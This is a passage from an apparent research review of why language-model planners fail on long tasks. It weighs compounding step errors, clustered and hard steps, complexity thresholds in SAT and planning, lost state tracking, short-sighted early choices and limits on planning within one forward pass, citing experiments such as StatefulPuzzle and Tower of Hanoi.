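A planner that repairs 90% of its errors can therefore complete plans as long as one that makes a tenth as many errors and repairs none. This assumes that it repairs each error immediately and introduces no new ones.

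Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, model slower repairs. In their illustration, a run with no errors has a 3% chance of developing one at each step. Until the error is fixed, it has a 5% chance at each step of causing irreversible failure. If the agent can't repair errors, about 10% of runs survive 100 steps. If it also has a 25% chance of recovering at each step, it fixes about five in six errors before they cause irreversible failure, and about 60% of runs survive.

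Actual agents often miss the opportunity to correct an error. Wang and colleagues examined 95 failed runs from six multi-agent systems, using Claude, an AI model, to label them. In 72% of the runs, the record contained evidence against the mistaken belief before the run failed, and in 88% of those cases no agent acted on it. Something flagged a problem in 31% of runs, but no response removed the error. Because the study covers only failed runs, it leaves out the cases where repair worked and can't be used to estimate the overall repair rate.

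Meyerson and colleagues built error correction into every step. Their system prompted GPT-4.1 mini for the same move several times, discarded answers that were too long or badly formatted, and counted each remaining answer as a vote. It accepted a move once that move had three more votes than any alternative. If errors are independent and occur 1 time in 1,000, the chance of accepting a wrong move is about one in a billion. The system solved the 20-disk Tower of Hanoi, which takes 1,048,575 moves, without a mistake.

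### Errors that come in clusters

*The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of research on long-running agents, concludes that measured declines are sometimes steeper and sometimes shallower than the simple formula predicts. One reason is that errors are often not independent.

When errors cluster in the same runs, an agent can complete more long jobs than the formula implies. As an extreme case, suppose an agent gets every step right in 99% of its runs and every step wrong in the rest. Its error rate is 1% at every step, but it completes 99% of jobs of any length.

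Real agents show a milder version of this. In *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026), agents doing software work got the next step wrong 3.0% of the time after a correct step and 40.4% of the time after a wrong one. At those rates, about 4.8% of an agent's steps would be wrong over a long run. If errors were independent at 4.8%, 37% of 20-step runs would have no mistakes. With the clustering, 54% would have none, because an agent that has made no mistakes faces only the 3% rate. *Recurrent Reasoning on Symbolic Puzzles* treats the formula for independent errors as an upper limit on success, on the grounds that one error makes the next more likely. That is wrong when a single error fails the run, since later errors can't make the result worse.

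In *APIFlow-Bench*, Wan, Nourian and colleagues (2026) tested the formula directly. They gave 19 models tasks in simulated web services, such as renewing an expired login and fetching a record, first one at a time and then in chains of up to 20. Multiplying the models' success rates on the single tasks predicts 41% success on the 20-task chains. The models achieved 74%, excluding groups of chains that no model passed.

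Wan and colleagues think part of the gap is real, because a model that handles the early tasks in a given service tends to handle the later ones. But part of it comes from the scoring, which counted only a chain's final result and the earlier results it depended on. Successful runs on the longest chains typically took 14 calls, fewer than one per task. The experiment shows that multiplying scores on separate tasks can be badly misleading, but it is weaker evidence about plans in which every step is necessary.

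Related errors can also make a drop steeper. *A model of errors in transformers* reports that *p*<sup>*n*</sup> fits poorly even on repetitive tasks such as arithmetic and the modified Tower of Hanoi. It proposes that small inaccuracies in the model's attention, the mechanism that selects which earlier tokens to use, build up with length and cause a wrong output once they pass a threshold. The formula has two adjustable numbers, a noise level *r* and the number of directions in which an error can plausibly go. With two such directions, it reduces to

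accuracy = 1 − e<sup>−1/(*rn*²)</sup>

If this gives 50% accuracy at some length, it gives 94% at half that length and 16% at double. A constant error rate would give 71% and 25%. The fall from 94% to 50% is 44 points, while a constant error rate can produce a fall of at most 25 points when the length doubles. Small errors can therefore cause a drop that is sharp in the stricter sense, without any failure to understand the task. The general formula fitted most of the eight tasks tested on three models from 2025, but it did not fit Gemini 2.5 Pro's results on ordinary addition at all.

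### When a few steps are much harder

If steps differ in difficulty, each step has its own probability in place of the single *p*, and the plan's chance of success is the product of these probabilities. In *Action Hallucination in Generative Vision-Language-Action Models*, Soh and Lim (2026) prove a version of this for robots, showing that a robot's chance of reaching the goal is at most the product of its best chances of making progress at each step.

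One unreliable step can greatly lower a plan's chance of success. If 99 steps each succeed 99.9% of the time and one step succeeds 50% of the time, the whole plan succeeds 45% of the time. The average error rate per step is 0.6%, and applying that rate to every step would overestimate the plan's success rate at 55%. A larger problem for an overseer is that short trials may never include the hard step.

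In *LEAD*, Pushkin and Abbé (2026) found such steps in Checker Jumping, one of Apple's puzzles. They supplied the solution method and asked for one move at a time. In Tower of Hanoi, o4-mini's error rate was at most 8% on every move, with up to 12 disks. In Checker Jumping, it made almost no errors on most moves, but it got a few moves wrong more than half the time once there were 12 checkers of each colour.

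Voting helped much less here because the model kept giving the same wrong answer. With voting, o4-mini solved 76% of puzzles with 11 checkers of each colour, which take 143 moves, but only 16% of those with 12, which take 168. At a constant error rate, it would have solved about 72% of the larger puzzles. Asking the model to work out the next eight moves, and pooling the answers from neighbouring positions, raised success on the larger puzzles to 56%. The hard moves differed between models, so a second model might catch errors that the first would repeat in every vote.

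### A decline that short tasks can forecast

If errors multiply at a steady rate, an agent that completes 98% of 20-step jobs should complete 82% of 200-step jobs and 36% of 1,000-step jobs. We can't make this kind of forecast from the other explanations. Results on short, loosely constrained problems don't predict how well the agent will do on tightly constrained ones, and an agent may handle twenty steps well because it hasn't yet lost track of anything.

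The forecast is also easy to test. Since ln P(success) = *n* ln(*p*), plotting the logarithm of the success rate against the number of steps should give a straight line. The chance of a first mistake at move 30 should also be the same in a 50-move plan as in a 500-move one. A line that bends downwards suggests that the error rate rises with length, or that longer plans contain hard steps that shorter ones don't. The o4-mini results in Checker Jumping do not fit the forecast.

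Estimating a very reliable agent's error rate takes a lot of data. Suppose an agent completes a hundred 20-step jobs without an error. Even after those 2,000 correct steps, its true error rate could still plausibly be as high as 0.15% per step. Its success rate on a 1,000-step job could then be anywhere from 22% to nearly 100%, even if every assumption behind the formula holds.

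## Third view: the problem itself becomes hard at a threshold

Suppose an agent has to schedule twenty talks, some of which must come before others. With a hundred free slots, it can place the talks one at a time and easily fix any clash. With only twenty slots, and speakers who are each free for just a few of them, an early choice can leave no slot for the last talk, and the agent has to go back and move talks it has already placed. Both schedules have twenty entries, but finding the second takes far more search.

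On the third view, planners fail suddenly when problems cross a threshold and become hard. The difficulty lies in the problem itself, so conventional programs run into it too. The evidence is strong for conventional programs but much weaker for language models. The explanation also doesn't fit Tower of Hanoi or most Blocksworld tests.

### How hard planning can get

Computer scientists sort problems into classes by how quickly the time or memory needed to solve them grows with the size of the problem. Three classes matter here:

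| Class | What it means | Planning example |
|---|---|---|
| P | A program can solve every case in time that grows as a fixed power of the size, such as its square or cube | Finding some Blocksworld plan |
| NP | A program can check a proposed solution that quickly, though finding one may take much longer | Is there a Blocksworld plan of at most 30 moves? |
| PSPACE | A program can solve every case with memory that grows as a fixed power of the size, however long it takes | Does a given planning problem have any plan? |

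A problem is *hard* for a class of problems if a fast method for it would give a fast method for every problem in the class. It is *complete* if it also belongs to the class. Most researchers expect problems that are complete for NP or PSPACE to have no fast general method, but nobody has proved it.

Bylander showed in *The Computational Complexity of Propositional STRIPS Planning* (1994) that deciding whether a plan exists is PSPACE-complete. STRIPS is the standard notation of facts, preconditions and effects that the Blocksworld rules use. A problem with *n* yes-or-no facts has 2<sup>*n*</sup> possible states, about a million for 20 facts and a quadrillion for 50. The shortest plan may have to pass through a large share of them.

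A program can nevertheless search for such a plan with little memory. To find out whether a plan of at most 1,024 steps leads from the start to the goal, it tries every possible state as a halfway point. For each one, it checks whether 512 steps are enough to get there and 512 more are enough to reach the goal. It splits each of these checks in the same way, and after ten halvings it only has to check single actions. The program stores only a handful of states at once, but it can take an enormous amount of time.

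Bylander showed that planning is as hard as any problem in PSPACE by translating each step of a computer with limited memory into a planning action. A plan can then reach its goal if and only if the computer reaches a given result. The translation works even if every action has only two preconditions and two effects.

Much of the difficulty comes from actions that undo earlier facts. If actions could only make facts true, no plan would need more steps than there are facts. The problem would then be in NP, though Bylander shows it would still be NP-complete. Even when each action has only one precondition and one effect, nobody knows whether planning is NP-complete, according to *Intermediate Results on the Complexity of STRIPS<sup>1</sup><sub>1</sub>* (Edelkamp, Fink and colleagues, 2026).

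### Why Blocksworld is easy unless the plan must be short

These results describe the hardest cases of planning in general, but a particular kind of planning problem can be much easier. Gupta and Nau (1992), in *On the complexity of blocks-world planning*, point out that any solvable Blocksworld problem has a simple solution, which is to put every block on the table and then build the goal stacks from the bottom up. This takes at most two moves per block, counting a pick-up and the following placement as one move.

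Finding the shortest plan is NP-hard because of what Gupta and Nau call deadlocks. Suppose A is on C and D is on E, and the goal is to have A on E and D on C. Each block is in the other's final place, so one of them has to be moved to the table first. Either one will do here, but in a large problem many deadlocks can overlap, and moving one block to the table may resolve several of them, so it is hard to find the fewest blocks that resolve them all.

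When there are no deadlocks, a planner can find the shortest plan by moving each block straight to its final place as soon as that is possible. This rule works on the example from the first section, which has no deadlock, even though the puzzle is famous for showing that subgoals can interfere. A planner that puts A on B too early has to undo its work.

Gupta and Nau also give a fast method whose plans are at most twice as long as the shortest. Asking an agent for the best possible plan may therefore make its task much harder than necessary, since a plan with some wasted moves is often good enough. The method also means that computational complexity can't explain why a model fails PlanBench's Blocksworld task, which accepts any valid plan.

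The easy method relies on a table with room for every block. If space on the table is limited and a block may not sit on a smaller one, the length of the shortest plan can grow exponentially with the number of blocks. Tower of Hanoi is one such problem, with disks of different sizes and three places to stack them.

### Where random problems stop having solutions

*Natural Language Satisfiability* (2025) notes that worst-case results reveal little about typical problems. To study typical problems, researchers generate them at random and vary how tightly they are constrained. The standard example is 3-SAT, an NP-complete version of satisfiability in which every constraint, or *clause*, involves three variables.

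A clause such as "*x* or *y* or not *z*" rules out only one of the eight ways to set its three variables: *x* false, *y* false and *z* true. A random setting of all the variables therefore satisfies a given clause with probability 7/8. There are 2<sup>*n*</sup> ways to set *n* variables, so a random formula with *m* clauses has on average

2<sup>*n*</sup> × (7/8)<sup>*m*</sup>

solutions. If there are α clauses per variable, then *m* = α*n* and the average is

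[2 × (7/8)<sup>α</sup>]<sup>*n*</sup>

This equals one when the expression in brackets equals one, which happens at α = ln(2)/ln(8/7), or about 5.19.

| Clauses per variable | Average solutions with 20 variables | Average solutions with 100 variables |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 24 | 8 million |
| 4.27 | 12 | 220,000 |
| 5 | 1.7 | 13 |
| 5.19 | 1 | 1 |
| 5.5 | 0.4 | 0.02 |
| 6 | 0.1 | 0.00002 |

If formulas have 0.02 solutions on average, at most 2% of them can have any solution. Formulas with a solution must therefore become rare above a ratio of 5.19. In experiments, though, about half of random formulas already have no solution at a ratio of 4.27.

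The average is misleading because solutions come in groups. If a solution leaves ten variables free to be true or false, there are 1,024 versions of it. A minority of formulas with huge numbers of solutions can keep the average at 220,000 while about half the formulas have none. The calculation therefore gives only an upper limit for the threshold.

It also shows why the change becomes more abrupt as problems grow. The number of variables is an exponent, so the same small change in the ratio has a larger effect when there are more variables. Going from 5 to 5.5 clauses per variable reduces the average about fourfold with 20 variables but about 800-fold with 100. This concerns only averages. However, *Many Hard Examples in Exact Phase Transitions* reports that the mathematician Ehud Friedgut made major progress in proving that the transition itself narrows as variables are added, which is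 the strict sense of a sharp drop from the first section.

### Why search is hardest in the middle

Programs that solve 3-SAT usually set one variable at a time and go back when they reach a contradiction. Their running time follows an *easy-hard-easy* pattern. It is short when the ratio of clauses to variables is low, longest near the threshold, and shorter again beyond it.

Mammen and Hogg describe the usual explanation in *A New Look at the Easy-Hard-Easy Pattern of Combinatorial Search Difficulty*. A problem with few constraints has many solutions, so a program soon finds one. When there are many constraints, a bad choice leads to a contradiction almost at once, so the program wastes little time on it. In between, solutions are scarce, and the program may make many more choices before it discovers that an earlier one was wrong.

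Their example used 10 variables with three possible values each, and constraints that ruled out particular pairs of values. The expected number of solutions fell to one at about 83 constraints, close to the measured peak in search effort, at about 85.

Mammen and Hogg then tested the explanation by comparing only problems with the same number of solutions. If the usual explanation were complete, adding constraints should have made these problems steadily easier, but with some search methods the peak remained. Among unsolvable problems, search cost was closely related to the size of the smallest part that is contradictory on its own. A contradiction among three variables is quicker to find than one that appears only when twenty are considered together.

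A sharp threshold doesn't guarantee hard problems either. Xu and Li give the example of 2-SAT, whose clauses have two variables each. Random cases stop having solutions at about one clause per variable, but a fast method solves every case. Finding a route that visits every point of a network exactly once is NP-complete and also has a known threshold, yet random cases are generally easy.

A faster algorithm for 3-SAT could lower the peak in search cost, but it wouldn't change the ratio of clauses to variables at which formulas stop having solutions. Completeness results would also still hold, since they only show that one problem can be translated into another.

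### Thresholds in random planning problems

Planning problems have thresholds too. In *Phase Transitions in Classical Planning*, Rintanen (2004) summarises a 1996 study in which Bylander generated random planning problems and varied the number of available actions. As the number of actions increased, the share of problems that had a plan went from almost none to almost all. In 3-SAT the change runs the other way, because extra clauses rule out possible solutions, while extra actions give a planner more options.

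Away from the threshold, Bylander's problems were easy. If there were too few actions, a program could usually show that a problem was unsolvable by finding a goal fact that no action could produce. If there were plenty, it could take whichever action brought it closer to the goal and never backtrack. These simple methods didn't solve the problems near the threshold.

Rintanen studied those harder problems. Each had 20 facts, the goal was to reverse all of them, and every action had three preconditions and two effects. Rintanen varied the number of actions per fact. In one set, roughly the same number of actions could change each fact. These problems were hardest at about 2 actions per fact, and nearly all had a plan soon after the ratio passed 6. In a second set, each fact only needed at least one action that could make it true and one that could make it false, and difficulty peaked at about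 2.5 actions per fact.

The transition became steeper when Rintanen increased the number of facts from 20 to 40 and 60. In the larger tests, Rintanen counted a problem as unsolvable if the best of the three planning programs didn't find a plan in time, so those curves are approximate. The programs also differed greatly in performance. One program, FF, solved nearly all the solvable 20-fact problems in the first set within ten minutes. With 40 facts, it solved at most 4.3% of the hardest ones, but about 90% at a ratio of 6.

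Two details weaken the comparison with 3-SAT. The hardest planning problems weren't at the ratio where half had plans. Rintanen also measured running times only for problems that had a plan, so the experiment shows that problems go from hard to easy as actions are added, but not whether they are also easy, as expected, when there are so few actions that almost no problem has a plan.

The shortest plan that would solve a problem was also shorter, on average, when more actions were available. At 9 actions per fact in the second set, it averaged only 12 steps. Someone who sorted these problems by plan length would find that longer plans were harder, even though the shortage of actions caused both the length and much of the difficulty. The same could happen in tests of language models if the designer lengthens the plan by making the task more restrictive.

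The ratio doesn't reliably identify individual hard problems. At every ratio, the best program solved at least half of the solvable 20-fact problems in about 0.2 seconds or less, but two problems at a ratio of 2.1 took it about 15 and 24 minutes. An overseer should expect more failures on tightly constrained jobs, but can't tell from the tightness alone whether the next one will fail.

### Do language models fail at the same threshold?

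In *Have Large Language Models Learned to Reason?*, Hazra, Venturato and colleagues (2025) tested models on 3-SAT problems rewritten as a restaurant order. Each diner likes some dishes and dislikes others, and is satisfied if the order includes a dish they like or leaves out one they dislike. The model had to produce an order that satisfied everyone or report that none exists. The problems had up to 10 dishes, and the ratio of diners to dishes ranged from 1 to 11.

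GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek V3 all followed the easy-hard-easy pattern. They did well at low and high ratios, but their accuracy fell to about 10% near the threshold. DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model, did better near the threshold than the others did in the easy regions. On 2-SAT, R1 was almost perfect, while the others again did worse near the threshold.

A model could produce this solver-like curve without doing much search. With 10 dishes and 10 diners, about 26% of all possible orders satisfy everyone, so a rough guess has a fair chance, but with 43 diners only about 0.3% do. At high ratios, almost every problem is impossible, so a model can score well by answering that no order exists whenever the list of diners is long. Hazra and colleagues suggest that models may use the length of the problem as a cue.

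The 2-SAT results also count against a purely computational explanation. A fast method solves every 2-SAT problem, so the lack of one can't explain the models' lower accuracy near the 2-SAT threshold. The 3-SAT problems were also small, with at most 1,024 possible orders, which a computer could check in an instant.

R1's written reasoning is better evidence of search, because the model tried options, found contradictions and went back. It also made mistakes that have little to do with the threshold. It once left out one of 48 clauses, and another time it treated a variable as set after undoing that choice. It sometimes stopped searching with parts of the search unexplored. A problem near the threshold needs more search, which gives the model more chances to make such mistakes, so the second, third and fourth views can all apply to the same failure.

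*Satisfiability Solving with LLMs* (Zhang, Chen and Chen, 2026) tested whether 12 models could tell if random 3-SAT formulas with 75 variables had a solution. Most models were nearly always right at 3.5 clauses per variable and nearly always wrong at 5 or more, even though the problems become easier again for a solver. GPT-5 and o1 did much better than the other models at these high ratios.

Most of the models simply tended to answer "satisfiable". A program that always gave this answer without reading the formula would almost always be right below the threshold and almost never above it. The drop in its accuracy would be steeper for formulas with more variables. By the strict definition, this would be a phase transition in accuracy, though the program does no reasoning. The simpler models in the two experiments seem to differ mainly in what they answered when they couldn't solve the problem.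 At high ratios, Hazra's scoring gave credit for answering "no solution", while Zhang's gave none for answering "satisfiable".

To reduce the effect of such habits, Zhang and colleagues made pairs of nearly identical formulas, one with a solution and one without, and gave credit only if a model got both right. GPT-5 succeeded on 79% of pairs with 25 variables and 35% with 50. Guessing each formula by coin flip would succeed on 25%. Only about a fifth of GPT-5's runs at 50 variables finished before timing out, so the 35% figure is uncertain. The ratio stayed between about 3.5 and 4 throughout, so the decline came with larger size, not with crossing the threshold. More variables mean both more search and more steps to get wrong, and the experiment doesn't separate the two.

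GPT-5 did much better on 2-SAT pairs, with strong results up to 50 variables. This supports the third view, because 2-SAT is computationally easier than 3-SAT with the same number of variables. But the 2-SAT formulas were probably also much shorter, which could explain some of the difference, since 2-SAT has shorter clauses and its threshold is at one clause per variable instead of 4.27.

Verma (2026), in *Solver-Hard Is Not Model-Hard*, tried to separate difficulty from the number of clauses per variable. Two families of formulas had nearly the same number of clauses per variable, about 2.7, but differed in how hard they were for a conventional solver. One came from highly interconnected networks called expanders, and the other from networks shaped like ladders. A third family was random formulas with 6 clauses per variable. None of the formulas had a solution. The second column below gives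 the typical number of contradictions the solver met at about 24 variables, and the columns after it show how often each model correctly answered that there was no solution.

| Formulas | Solver's contradictions | Llama 3.3 70B | Llama 4 Maverick | Mistral Large 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expander | 113 | 18% | 53% | 30% |
| Ladder | 33 | 38% | 22% | 47% |
| Random | 11 | 27% | 0% | 2% |

Accuracy doesn't rise from the top row to the bottom for any of the three models, as it would if the same problems were hard for models and solvers. Two models did better on ladder formulas than on expander formulas, but Llama 4 did worse. Two models almost always failed on the random formulas that were easiest for the solver.

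Superficial changes sometimes mattered more. On another family of formulas, Verma renamed the variables and shuffled the clauses, which leaves the logic unchanged. Llama 3.3's accuracy fell from 100% to about 7%. Llama 4 was wrong on nearly all of these formulas before and after the change.

Verma reports that the expander formulas took the solver up to 51 times as much work as the ladder ones. That gap appeared at about 60 variables, but the models answered questions with only 12 to 30. At 12 to 24 variables, the gap was less than fourfold, so the experiment is a weaker test than the 51-fold figure suggests. The models also gave only yes-or-no answers, which can be right by luck. The results show that solver difficulty is a poor predictor of which small problems these models get wrong, but not that models avoid the work of search on large ones.

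### What this explains about long plans

The thresholds in these experiments depend on how tightly a problem is constrained, but the failures that started the debate appeared as plans got longer. In Tower of Hanoi, there are at most three legal moves at any point, and a simple rule determines the right one. Adding a disk makes the solution longer but doesn't create new choices for a solver that follows the rule. The drop at around 8 disks can't come from a threshold in search difficulty unless the model searches instead of following the rule.

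River Crossing fits the third view better. Gemini 2.5 Pro did worse on five pairs with a boat that holds three than on 100 pairs with a boat that holds four, so tightness mattered more than length, as in the random problems. But five pairs, two banks and one boat allow at most 2,048 arrangements, so a program can easily solve even the tight version by checking them all. A language model can therefore fail on a problem because it leaves little slack, even when the problem is too small for complexity theory to matter.

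If a shortage of options causes the failures, as the third view holds, then giving the planner more options should restore success even when the plan stays equally long. More options should make little difference if errors multiply at a constant rate, as in the second view. The clearest test would compare planning problems with the same shortest plan length but different tightness. None of Hazra, Zhang and Verma ran this test, because all three used satisfiability problems, which have no plan length.

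An overseer needs to check an agent's answer to a tightly constrained problem differently depending on whether the agent claims to have found a solution or reports that none exists. If it claims to have found one, it should supply the whole schedule or plan, which a program can check quickly. *Evaluating Robustness of Reasoning Models on Parameterized Logical Problems* (2026) scores models this way, because a model that says "satisfiable" too often can otherwise look more accurate than it is. A report that no solution exists is harder to verify, since there may be no short proof to check. The overseer can give the problem to a solver that can prove impossibility before anyone drops a requirement or abandons the job.

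## Fourth view: the model loses track of the situation

Suppose an agent clearing an office puts a key in a red box, carries the box to the storeroom, and needs the key twenty actions later. If its notes still list the key as being on the desk, it will go to the desk. That would be sensible if the notes were right, so the mistake is in *state tracking*, which means keeping a correct record of the situation after each action.

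On the fourth view, a model can keep track of only so much changing, interdependent information. It plans well within that limit, but beyond it, the model loses track of the current state and chooses actions for a situation that no longer exists. Success then depends on how much the model has to track, rather than on the number of steps or the scarcity of solutions.

The most direct evidence comes from one simulated puzzle, where success drops very steeply as the puzzle grows and the agent's record usually goes wrong before its actions do. But nobody has shown that the faulty record causes the failures in that puzzle, and in other experiments agents fail even when they have a correct record.

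### A steep drop in one puzzle

Song and Cai built three simulated worlds in which a program tracks the true state after every action. In one, the agent finds its way through rooms with locked doors. In another, it calls software tools that need the results of earlier calls. The main results come from the third, StatefulPuzzle, where the agent moves objects between rooms and containers to complete subgoals in a fixed order.

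The experiment varied state size and dependency. *State size* is the total number of rooms, containers and items. A puzzle of size 5 has two rooms, one container and two items, while one of size 20 has five rooms, six containers and nine items. *Dependency* is the number of conditions that must hold before the agent can complete a subgoal.

At each step, the agent calls the model three times. One call chooses an action, and another updates a written record of the world after the action takes effect. The third judges whether the action was valid, but its verdict has no effect on the run. Claude Haiku 4.5 attempted 100 puzzles at each of 16 combinations of size and dependency, with at most 40 actions per puzzle. GPT-4o mini attempted at least 100 at each of 12 combinations. The table gives success rates for Haiku 4.5 first, then GPT-4o mini.

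| State size | 1 condition | 2 conditions | 4 conditions | 6 conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 100% / 99% | 100% / 100% | 100% / 97% | 100% / 98% |
| 10 | 100% / 92% | 100% / 68% | 72% / 64% | 20% / 58% |
| 20 | 0% / 46% | 0% / 9% | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% |
| 40 | 0% / – | 0% / – | 0% / – | 0% / – |

Haiku's success rate fell from 100% to zero between sizes 10 and 20, which easily passes the 30-point test Song and Cai had set in advance. Extra conditions made no difference at size 5, where Haiku always succeeded, or at size 20, where it always failed. They made a large difference at size 10, as one would expect if the model was close to its limit.

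Each size in the grid is double the one before, so even a gradual decline could look abrupt. To check this, Song and Cai ran Haiku at every size from 11 to 19, with one condition per subgoal. It solved all 50 puzzles at size 12, 78% at size 13, 52% at size 14 and 1 of 78 at size 15.

For this model and puzzle, success fell faster than a constant error rate can plausibly explain, so the drop is sharp in the stricter sense. Even if Haiku's true success rate at size 12 was only 94%, and the number of steps grew in proportion to size, it would still have solved more than 90% of the puzzles at size 15 with a constant error rate.

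### What else could cause the drop

Larger puzzles are also longer, with two subgoals at size 5, three at size 10, four at size 20 and six at size 40. So from size 10 to size 20, the agent has to complete an extra subgoal as well as keep track of more objects. One more subgoal wouldn't cause such a steep fall at a constant error rate, but it could matter more if the number of actions is also limited.

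Every puzzle in the main grid had the same limit of 40 actions. If an agent usually needs 38 actions at one size and 42 at the next, its success rate will drop sharply between the two sizes even if it never loses track of the situation. The test's action limit would then be causing the drop, as the first view holds.

Song and Cai varied the limit only at size 10 with six conditions. Success was zero with 10 or 20 actions, 12% with 40 and 32% with 80, based on 25 runs each at the two higher limits. A finer scan between 22 and 55 actions found no steady rise, and they concluded that the limit enables success but doesn't set the boundary. That conclusion is reasonable at size 10, but they didn't test a higher limit at sizes 15 to 20, where it would be most informative. GPT-4o mini solved 46% of the easiest size-20 puzzles within 40 actions, so the limit doesn't make those puzzles impossible,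 though a less efficient agent might still run out of actions.

Results near the boundary were also unstable. The setting with size 10, six conditions and 40 actions had a 20% success rate in the main grid, but as the baseline in four side experiments its success rates were 8%, 12%, 20% and 40%. Differences of 10 or 20 points in the side experiments therefore mean little.

One side experiment counts somewhat against the third view. The success rate stayed between 16% and 20% as the number of options at each step went from 2 to 16, so a growing number of choices is unlikely to be the main difficulty here.

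The choice of puzzle also favoured a clear result. Before the main experiment, Song and Cai ran a pilot with two models and ten runs per setting. They had decided in advance to pick a world where both models got steadily worse as dependency rose, with a largest drop of at least 20 points. Only StatefulPuzzle qualified. The two models' curves had different shapes in the locked-door world, and one model's success didn't fall at all in the tool-calling world.

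The selection rule concerned dependency, but the steepest drop involved state size, so the selection didn't guarantee the main result. It does mean that two of the three worlds didn't show the neat pattern, and nobody knows how often it occurs elsewhere. Song and Cai limit their main claim to StatefulPuzzle and, as noted in the first section, don't claim a phase transition in the physics sense.

### Do stronger models have higher limits?

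Song and Cai estimate the size at which each model would solve half the puzzles with one condition per subgoal:

| Model | Year of release | Size at 50% success | Sizes behind the estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 2024 | Below 10 | Never above 50% at the sizes tested |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 2025 | 14.0 | Every size from 10 to 20 |
| GPT-4o | 2024 | 15.6 | 10 and 20 |
| GPT-4o mini | 2024 | 18.9 | 10 and 20 |

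They conclude that stronger models raise the limit but do not remove it. The table gives poor support to the first half of that claim. GPT-4o is larger and generally stronger than GPT-4o mini, yet its limit is lower. Haiku 4.5 is newer than both, and its limit is lower still.

The two OpenAI figures are also less precise than they look. They match straight lines drawn between the results at sizes 10 and 20, so GPT-4o's actual drop could be almost anywhere between those sizes. The reported effect sizes imply that GPT-4o solved about 10% of the size-20 puzzles with one condition, compared with 46% for GPT-4o mini. At size 10 with six conditions, GPT-4o solved about 80% and GPT-4o mini 58%, so a single "capacity" number can't describe both results.

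All four models are small or old, so the sizes at which they failed say little about current systems.

### The record usually goes wrong first

The steep drop fits a limit on state tracking, but it could have other causes. The step-by-step records offer more specific evidence. After every action, Song and Cai compared the agent's written record with the true state. They divided the number of facts the two had in common by the number of distinct facts across both. If each has ten facts and six are shared, the score is 6/14, or 43%. They counted the record as lost once its average score over the last five steps fell below 50%.

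In most runs with both a lost record and an invalid action, the record was lost first, typically by two steps, and the invalid action never came first. Because the score is an average over five steps, the record had probably begun to deteriorate even earlier.

A limit of 40 actions can't explain this pattern, because it wouldn't make the record wrong at step 20. But the order of events is weaker evidence than it first appears. Song and Cai had predicted that the record, the validity of the actions and the model's judgement of its own actions would collapse together. The account in which the record goes first came only after that prediction failed its test. The order also depends on the 50% cut-off. With a lower cut-off, the record would count as lost later, and in some runs the invalid action might come first.

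The fact that errors in the record come first also doesn't show that they cause the failure. A heavy load of information might independently harm both the record and the choice of action. Errors in the record might also lead to more errors, since models tend to make more mistakes when their context contains earlier ones (self-conditioning). One test is to replace the agent's record with the true state and see whether the agent succeeds again. Song and Cai list an external record of this kind as future work.

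Tests on Tower of Hanoi have come close to that experiment. Su and colleagues gave models a tool that reported the true position, but the models still fell into loops. Meyerson and colleagues gave their model both the true position and the solution method, and it rarely went wrong. In that puzzle, the models needed to know what to do next as well as what the current situation was.

### Early choices that can't be undone

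A planner can know its current situation exactly and still begin with a step that ruins the plan. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Why Reasoning Fails to Plan* that this is a major cause of failure on long tasks. They had models answer questions by moving through a knowledge graph, a network of facts that might link a film to its director and the director to a birthplace. Each model received a part of the network that was certain to contain a route to the answer, so missing information or uncertainty about the current state could not explain a failure.

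The main tests used Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024, with four ways of choosing a route:

- Step by step, the model takes whichever link looks best now.
- Beam search keeps several of the best-looking partial routes.
- Lookahead tries out a few further steps before choosing.
- FLARE, the method that Wang and colleagues propose, simulates many possible routes and scores each as a whole. It uses those scores to choose one step, then plans again from the new position.

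The test for short-sightedness used traps, which were links that looked best at the first step but led to a bad part of the network.

| Method | Average step of first error | Recovered after first error | Took the trap at the first step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step by step | 1.6 | 5% | 56% |
| Beam search | 2.0 | 11% | 72% |
| Lookahead | 2.8 | 22% | 24% |
| FLARE | 3.2 | 30% | 18% |

The step-by-step planner usually went wrong at the first or second step and rarely recovered. Beam search delayed the first error slightly but took the trap even more often, because it still scored routes by how good they looked so far.

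Wang and colleagues then forced the first step to be correct, and the methods did equally well. When they instead forced the model into the trap, every method failed. The first result suggests that most of the difference between the methods came from the opening choice. The second is less informative because it follows largely from how they built the traps.

They also prove that judging steps by immediate appeal can be arbitrarily bad. Suppose option A looks slightly better than option B, but B leads to a reward of 1,000 on the next step and A leads to nothing. A planner that picks the best-looking option takes A and misses the reward, which could be any size. Keeping the ten best-looking options doesn't help if eleven options that lead to nothing look better than B. Looking one step ahead solves this case, but a planner that looks any fixed distance ahead can fail in the same way if the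 reward lies just beyond that distance.

Limited lookahead can also make success drop suddenly. A planner that always looks three steps ahead will avoid a trap whose consequences appear within three steps, but may walk into one whose consequences appear at the fourth. Its success rate can therefore drop sharply when the delay grows from three steps to four, even if it tracks the state perfectly and carries out every step correctly.

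The argument treats ordinary written reasoning as a series of short-sighted choices. That fits the step-by-step method in the experiment, but it fits reasoning models less well because they can back out of a bad move before they answer. The paper's results on ALFWorld, a set of simulated household tasks, support this distinction. FLARE succeeded on 77.8% of tasks, compared with 61.3% for an ordinary step-by-step agent. An agent trained through trial and reward to reason before acting reached 77.4% without FLARE's search, so training can apparently provide much of the same foresight.

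### How far models can plan without writing

If a model's foresight depends on written reasoning, it matters how far ahead the model can plan without writing anything down. A language model produces each token in one run through its layers, called a *forward pass*. Xu, Jettkant and Ruis (2026), in *The Depth Ceiling*, tested how many planning steps a model can carry out in one pass.

Their task uses a star-shaped network, with several branches of equal length running out from a centre. The model is given the list of connections and the name of the point at the end of one branch, and must immediately name the first point on that branch. The branches look alike from the centre, so the model has to trace the connections between the centre and the target. With five branches, picking one of the centre's neighbours at random is right 20% of the time. Xu and colleagues generously counted a model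 as able to plan at a given depth if it did detectably better than such guessing with at least one number of branches.

| Model | Greatest depth reached | How it learned the task |
|---|---|---|
| Small transformer, 1.6 million parameters | 3 steps | Trained from scratch |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 3 steps | Extra training on the task |
| Qwen3 32B and GPT-4o | 5 steps | Extra training on the task |
| GPT-5.4, with written reasoning switched off | 7 steps | Examples in the prompt |

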